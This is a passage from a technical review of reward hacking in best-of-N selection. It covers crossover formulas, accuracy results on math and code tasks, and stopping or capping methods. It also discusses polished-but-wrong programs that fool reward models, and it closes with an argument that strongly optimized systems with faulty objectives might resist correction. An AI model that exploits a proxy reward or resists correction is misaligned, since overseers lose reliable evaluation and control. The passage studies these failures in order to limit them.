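In the reward-hacking case, setting the two approximate maxima equal gives a crossover at

N\* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where c stands for correct answers and w for wrong ones. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, N\* is about 260.

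Yano and colleagues describe N\* as a rough scale rather than the exact best N, although it matched the observed optimum well in their synthetic tests. N\* can be far from the best N. Suppose half of all answers are correct, the correct scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the incorrect scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3. Accuracy then peaks at about 71% near N = 15. It is still 64% at N\*, which is about 260, and doesn't fall back to 50% until N is about 3,500. The peak comes before N\* because accuracy starts to fall as soon as the chance that an incorrect answer has the top score begins to rise, well before that chance reaches 50%. It reaches 50% later than the formula predicts because √(2 ln N) overstates the maximum of a normal sample at ordinary N.

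The formula is also very sensitive to the difference in spread. If the difference were 0.2 instead of 0.3, N\* would be about 270,000, and if it were 0.4, N\* would be 23. Small errors in estimating the two standard deviations therefore make the prediction almost useless.

Even when correct answers' scores have both a higher mean and a larger standard deviation than incorrect answers' scores, best-of-N improves much more slowly than a perfect selector. A perfect selector fails only if all N answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)^N if a share p of answers are correct. Let r be the ratio of the correct answers' standard deviation to the incorrect answers'. If scores are normally distributed, the failure rate of best-of-N shrinks like N^(−(r² − 1)), apart from slower-changing factors. For r = 1.2, this is N^(−0.44).

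### Accuracy over thousands of samples

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on the same answers whose score distributions they had examined. They had 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem–model pairs, with problems from school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. They simulated best-of-N selection 1,000 times at each N with each of the six reward models.

In 71% of the cases they examined, the condition for reward hacking held: correct answers had a higher average score and a smaller variance than incorrect ones. Average accuracy still kept rising under all four reward models for which they tabulate detailed results. Under an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, for example, it rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192.

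The average doesn't show the declines on some problems. On the problems that Yano and colleagues class as reward hacking, accuracy under the same Skywork model fell from 15.7% to 4.9%. They selected these problems based on how accuracy changed on them, so the size of this fall doesn't indicate how common such declines are.

The condition can hold so often without lowering average accuracy partly because the crossover may require more samples than is practical to draw. The published means and variances imply an N\* of roughly 20 for school mathematics problems answered by a Llama model and scored by a reward model called RAMO, but above 10²⁰ for competition problems answered by a Pythia model and scored by the smallest Skywork model. Both estimates combine many problems and assume normally distributed scores, so they show only how widely the crossover can vary.

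### Failures in code generation

Gui and colleagues used public data from 2024 with fewer answers per prompt but more kinds of task. The five tasks were mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions, and writing short Python programs (the MBPP+ benchmark). Each task had about 500 prompts, and for each prompt one of four language models wrote all 32 answers. Thirteen reward models scored the answers in every task, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

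For each combination, Gui and colleagues compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers to a prompt with the accuracy of all 32. The top four were less accurate than the full set in six combinations, all on the programming task.

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
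| Nemotron 340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling 7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

In most of these cases, the proxy was poor overall, not just in its tail. Four of the six reward models ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, so selecting on their scores did harm from the second draw onwards. Only Eurus had a statistically significant rise and fall, and it was barely better than chance at ranking pairs. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, was among the failures.

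The outcome also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Among programs by Llama 3 8B, Eurus's top-scoring ones were correct 13 percentage points more often than average, but among those by Claude 3 Haiku, they were correct 13 points less often. The other five reward models' top-scoring programs were also correct more often than average for some language models and less often for others.

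Incorrect programs with top scores looked more polished than other incorrect programs. They were about 13% longer and more likely to be valid Python, to define the required function and to include a description of it. These differences suggest that scoring errors depend on the content of the program, whereas the simplest tail models treat errors as independent noise. The differences don't prove what caused the high scores.

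With only 32 answers per prompt, faults near the very top could easily go unnoticed, because the chance that at least one answer falls in the top 1% is only 28%. The 59 combinations without a negative result are therefore evidence about small N, not about the thousands of samples that Yano and colleagues studied.

### A decline that came from the input format

In a separate experiment, Gui and colleagues examined answers further up the ranking. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generated 256 answers to each of 500 competition math problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 school math problems (GSM8K). Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it, which gave 16 combinations of problem set, reward model and input.

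Only one combination had a statistically significant downturn. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored MATH-500 answers without the question, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at N = 256. The 1% of answers it scored highest were 3.1 points less accurate than average. When it scored answers with the question, the top 1% were 5.4 points more accurate than average.

Two further tests contradict the explanation that the missing question caused the failure. In the failing case, the reward model received the answer as though a user had written it. For the new tests, Gui and colleagues restored the usual format, in which a user asks and an assistant replies, and changed only the question.

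| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Pairs ranked correctly | Accuracy of top 1% compared with average | Best N tested | Accuracy lost by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | +5.4 points | 64 | 0.5 points |
| "Question omitted" and answer | 70% | +4.9 points | 96 | 0.8 points |
| Another problem's question and answer | 61% | +2.3 points | 16 | 1.0 points |
| Answer alone, as a user's message | 58% | −3.1 points | 4 | 6.0 points |

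The losses in the first three rows are not statistically significant. Even a mismatched question did much less damage than the answer alone, so the change of format probably contributed to the failure. In the failing case, the top 1% of answers were shorter than the rest, had fewer equations and were less likely to state a final answer in the expected form, so the cause was not a simple preference for long answers.

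### Ways to limit selection

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that does not require knowing which answers are correct. During sampling, the rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the distribution with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. Sampling stops if the other distribution has the larger spread and the estimated crossover N\* is no larger than the number of answers already drawn. The rule always draws at least 32 answers because the approximation is unreliable below that.

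The table shows its results for a planned budget of 8,192 answers. "Declining problems" are those that Yano and colleagues class as reward hacking.

| Reward model | All problems, no early stop | All problems, early stop | Declining problems, no early stop | Declining problems, early stop | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork 4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
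| Skywork 8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen Institute's Llama 8B | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule mainly saves compute while keeping accuracy about the same. On problems where accuracy declines as N grows, it recovers only part of the loss. With the smallest Skywork model, stopping at N = 256 would have given 16.3% accuracy on those problems, about twice what the rule achieved.

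The rule also depends on correct answers having the higher mean score. Incorrect answers had the higher mean in 11% of cases. In most of these they also had the larger spread, so the rule never triggers and sampling continues. In about 1.4% of cases, incorrect answers had the higher mean and the smaller spread, and stopping early could prevent a recovery at larger N. Yano and colleagues suggest requiring a gap of at least 1 between the two means, which reduces the share of such cases to 0.4%.

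Gui and colleagues instead use correctness labels to choose a maximum N. They split the prompts in half. If the top four answers in one half are less accurate than average, they find the best N up to 32 on that half and apply it to the other. Otherwise they keep N = 32. Over all 65 combinations, this cap raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points compared with always using N = 32. On the six combinations with a negative top end, it raised accuracy by 9.2 points.

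Soft best-of-N did almost as well as the cap. It draws N answers and picks one at random, giving more weight to higher scores. A parameter λ sets the strength of this weighting, from equal weights at λ = 0 to ordinary best-of-N as λ becomes very large. Gui and colleagues tested a rank-based version, with λ chosen on the labelled half. It gained 0.68 points overall and 9.2 points on the six problem cases, and neither difference from the cap was statistically clear.

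Measuring the top end also had little practical advantage over measuring pairwise accuracy, which predicted where a cap would help almost as well. The reward models with a bad top end also ranked pairs poorly in general. For the four worst, the best cap was N = 1, which means ignoring the reward model. A developer with labels would discover that from either measurement.

HedgeTune, the method of Khalaf and colleagues, also requires true rewards for a sample of answers. It estimates the calibration curve from them and looks for the N at which the expected goal stops rising. Differentiating the best-of-N identity with respect to N gives the condition

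∫ Q(τ) · (1 + N ln τ) · τ^(N−1) dτ = 0.

HedgeTune solves this condition numerically and rounds N to a whole number. It can also tune λ in soft best-of-N, or the average sample size in best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws a random number of answers. Best-of-Poisson closely approximates the ideal KL-penalized optimizer. When scores are uniformly distributed, it needs at most 0.007 nats more divergence than that optimizer to reach the same expected score. If the calibration curve turns more than once, the condition can have several solutions, some of which are low points.

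Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a proxy they had deliberately reversed among the highest scores. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, well-tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from about N = 50. They then trained small reward models, with 44 million parameters, on preferences from a larger model whose scores served as the true reward. Where the true reward rose and then fell as selection strengthened, tuning found the peak. Some of the small models' scores conflicted with the true reward throughout, and for those models the best choice was no selection.

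*Best-of-Tails*, by Hsu and colleagues (2026), adjusts selection using only the tail of the scores. It applies the Hill estimator to normalized scores, then selects aggressively if the tail is light and conservatively if it is heavy. The method requires no labels, but it assumes that heavy-tailed scores are unreliable. Yano and colleagues object that best-of-N can keep improving with heavy-tailed scores if the heavy tail belongs to the correct answers.

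Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a pessimistic rule that doesn't automatically select the highest-scoring response and is designed not to get worse as N grows. Gui and colleagues couldn't compare their cap with this rule or with *Best-of-Tails* because their data lacked the base-model probabilities that, they say, the pessimistic rule requires and the normalized scores that *Best-of-Tails* requires. They did find that a wide upper tail of scores predicted failures poorly. This is relevant to *Best-of-Tails* but doesn't test it, since they used a simpler statistic.

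| Method | Information it needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping (Yano and colleagues) | Scores of the answers so far | The higher-scoring group is the correct one, and scores are roughly normal |
| Held-out cap (Gui and colleagues) | Correctness of a sample of answers | New prompts and answers resemble the labelled ones |
| HedgeTune (Khalaf and colleagues) | True rewards for a sample of answers | The same, and the calibration curve turns at most once |
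| *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu and colleagues) | Normalized scores | A heavy tail of scores means unreliable scores |
| Pessimistic rule (Huang and colleagues) | Scores and base-model probabilities | The degree of caution suits the size of the errors |

Methods without labels take less work, but you can't tell from scores alone whether the group with the widest spread is the good answers or the bad ones, so each of these methods has to make an assumption about it. Methods with labels avoid this problem only under conditions like those in the labelled sample, which can be narrow. In the Eurus results, a cap suited to Claude 3 Haiku's programs would have been wrong for Llama 3's.

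### The case for a principled limit

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers should limit the optimization of general-purpose AI systems as a matter of principle. Training never fully achieves its stated objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and training algorithms stop short of the optimum. The objective is also a proxy for what developers want, which nobody can fully specify. They argue that nobody can determine in advance when further optimization will start to do harm, because nobody knows how the remaining error is distributed. They suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity.

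They add that this matters most for systems that act on their own. Many goals are easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so they expect a strongly optimized system with a faulty objective to resist correction, which could make passing the breaking point irreversible.

The best-of-N evidence supports the view that breaking points are hard to predict. A modest change in the difference in spread moves the theoretical crossover from 260 to 270,000. Removing the question and changing the chat format together moved the best N for one reward model from 64 to 4. A pool of answers also can't show what happens when N exceeds the pool's size, because a fault too rare to appear in the pool can still dominate at larger N.

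The breaking point can sometimes be located beforehand. When answers can be checked, a labelled sample shows where accuracy peaks within the tested range, and Gui and colleagues confirmed on separate prompts that the resulting caps on N helped. However, in the data of Yano and colleagues, a uniform limit of N = 32 on every problem would have lowered average accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points compared with N = 8,192.

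Maier and colleagues also consider it a plausible default that strong optimization becomes actively harmful. They reason that avoiding this requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal, which they think is unlikely for complex human preferences. Under the earlier theorems, avoiding harm requires less. An independent normal error never stops an unbounded goal from rising, and the expected goal can fall below its base mean only if the error depends on the goal. Such dependence is plausible, and the polished but incorrect programs look like an example. But not knowing the error's distribution isn't evidence that the distribution is harmful, and the highest-scoring answers were no worse than average in 59 of the 65 combinations.

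However, Maier and colleagues are concerned with training rather than choosing among finished answers, and with goals that are harder to check than a mathematics answer. To find where accuracy peaks, researchers had to select past the peak and observe the loss. This is harmless with stored answers to test problems, but if a system's mistakes take effect as it acts, the same experiment could cause the damage it is meant to prevent. In that situation, the evidence supports keeping optimization within the range that people have already tested safely, although it doesn't show how far beyond that range the losses would begin.
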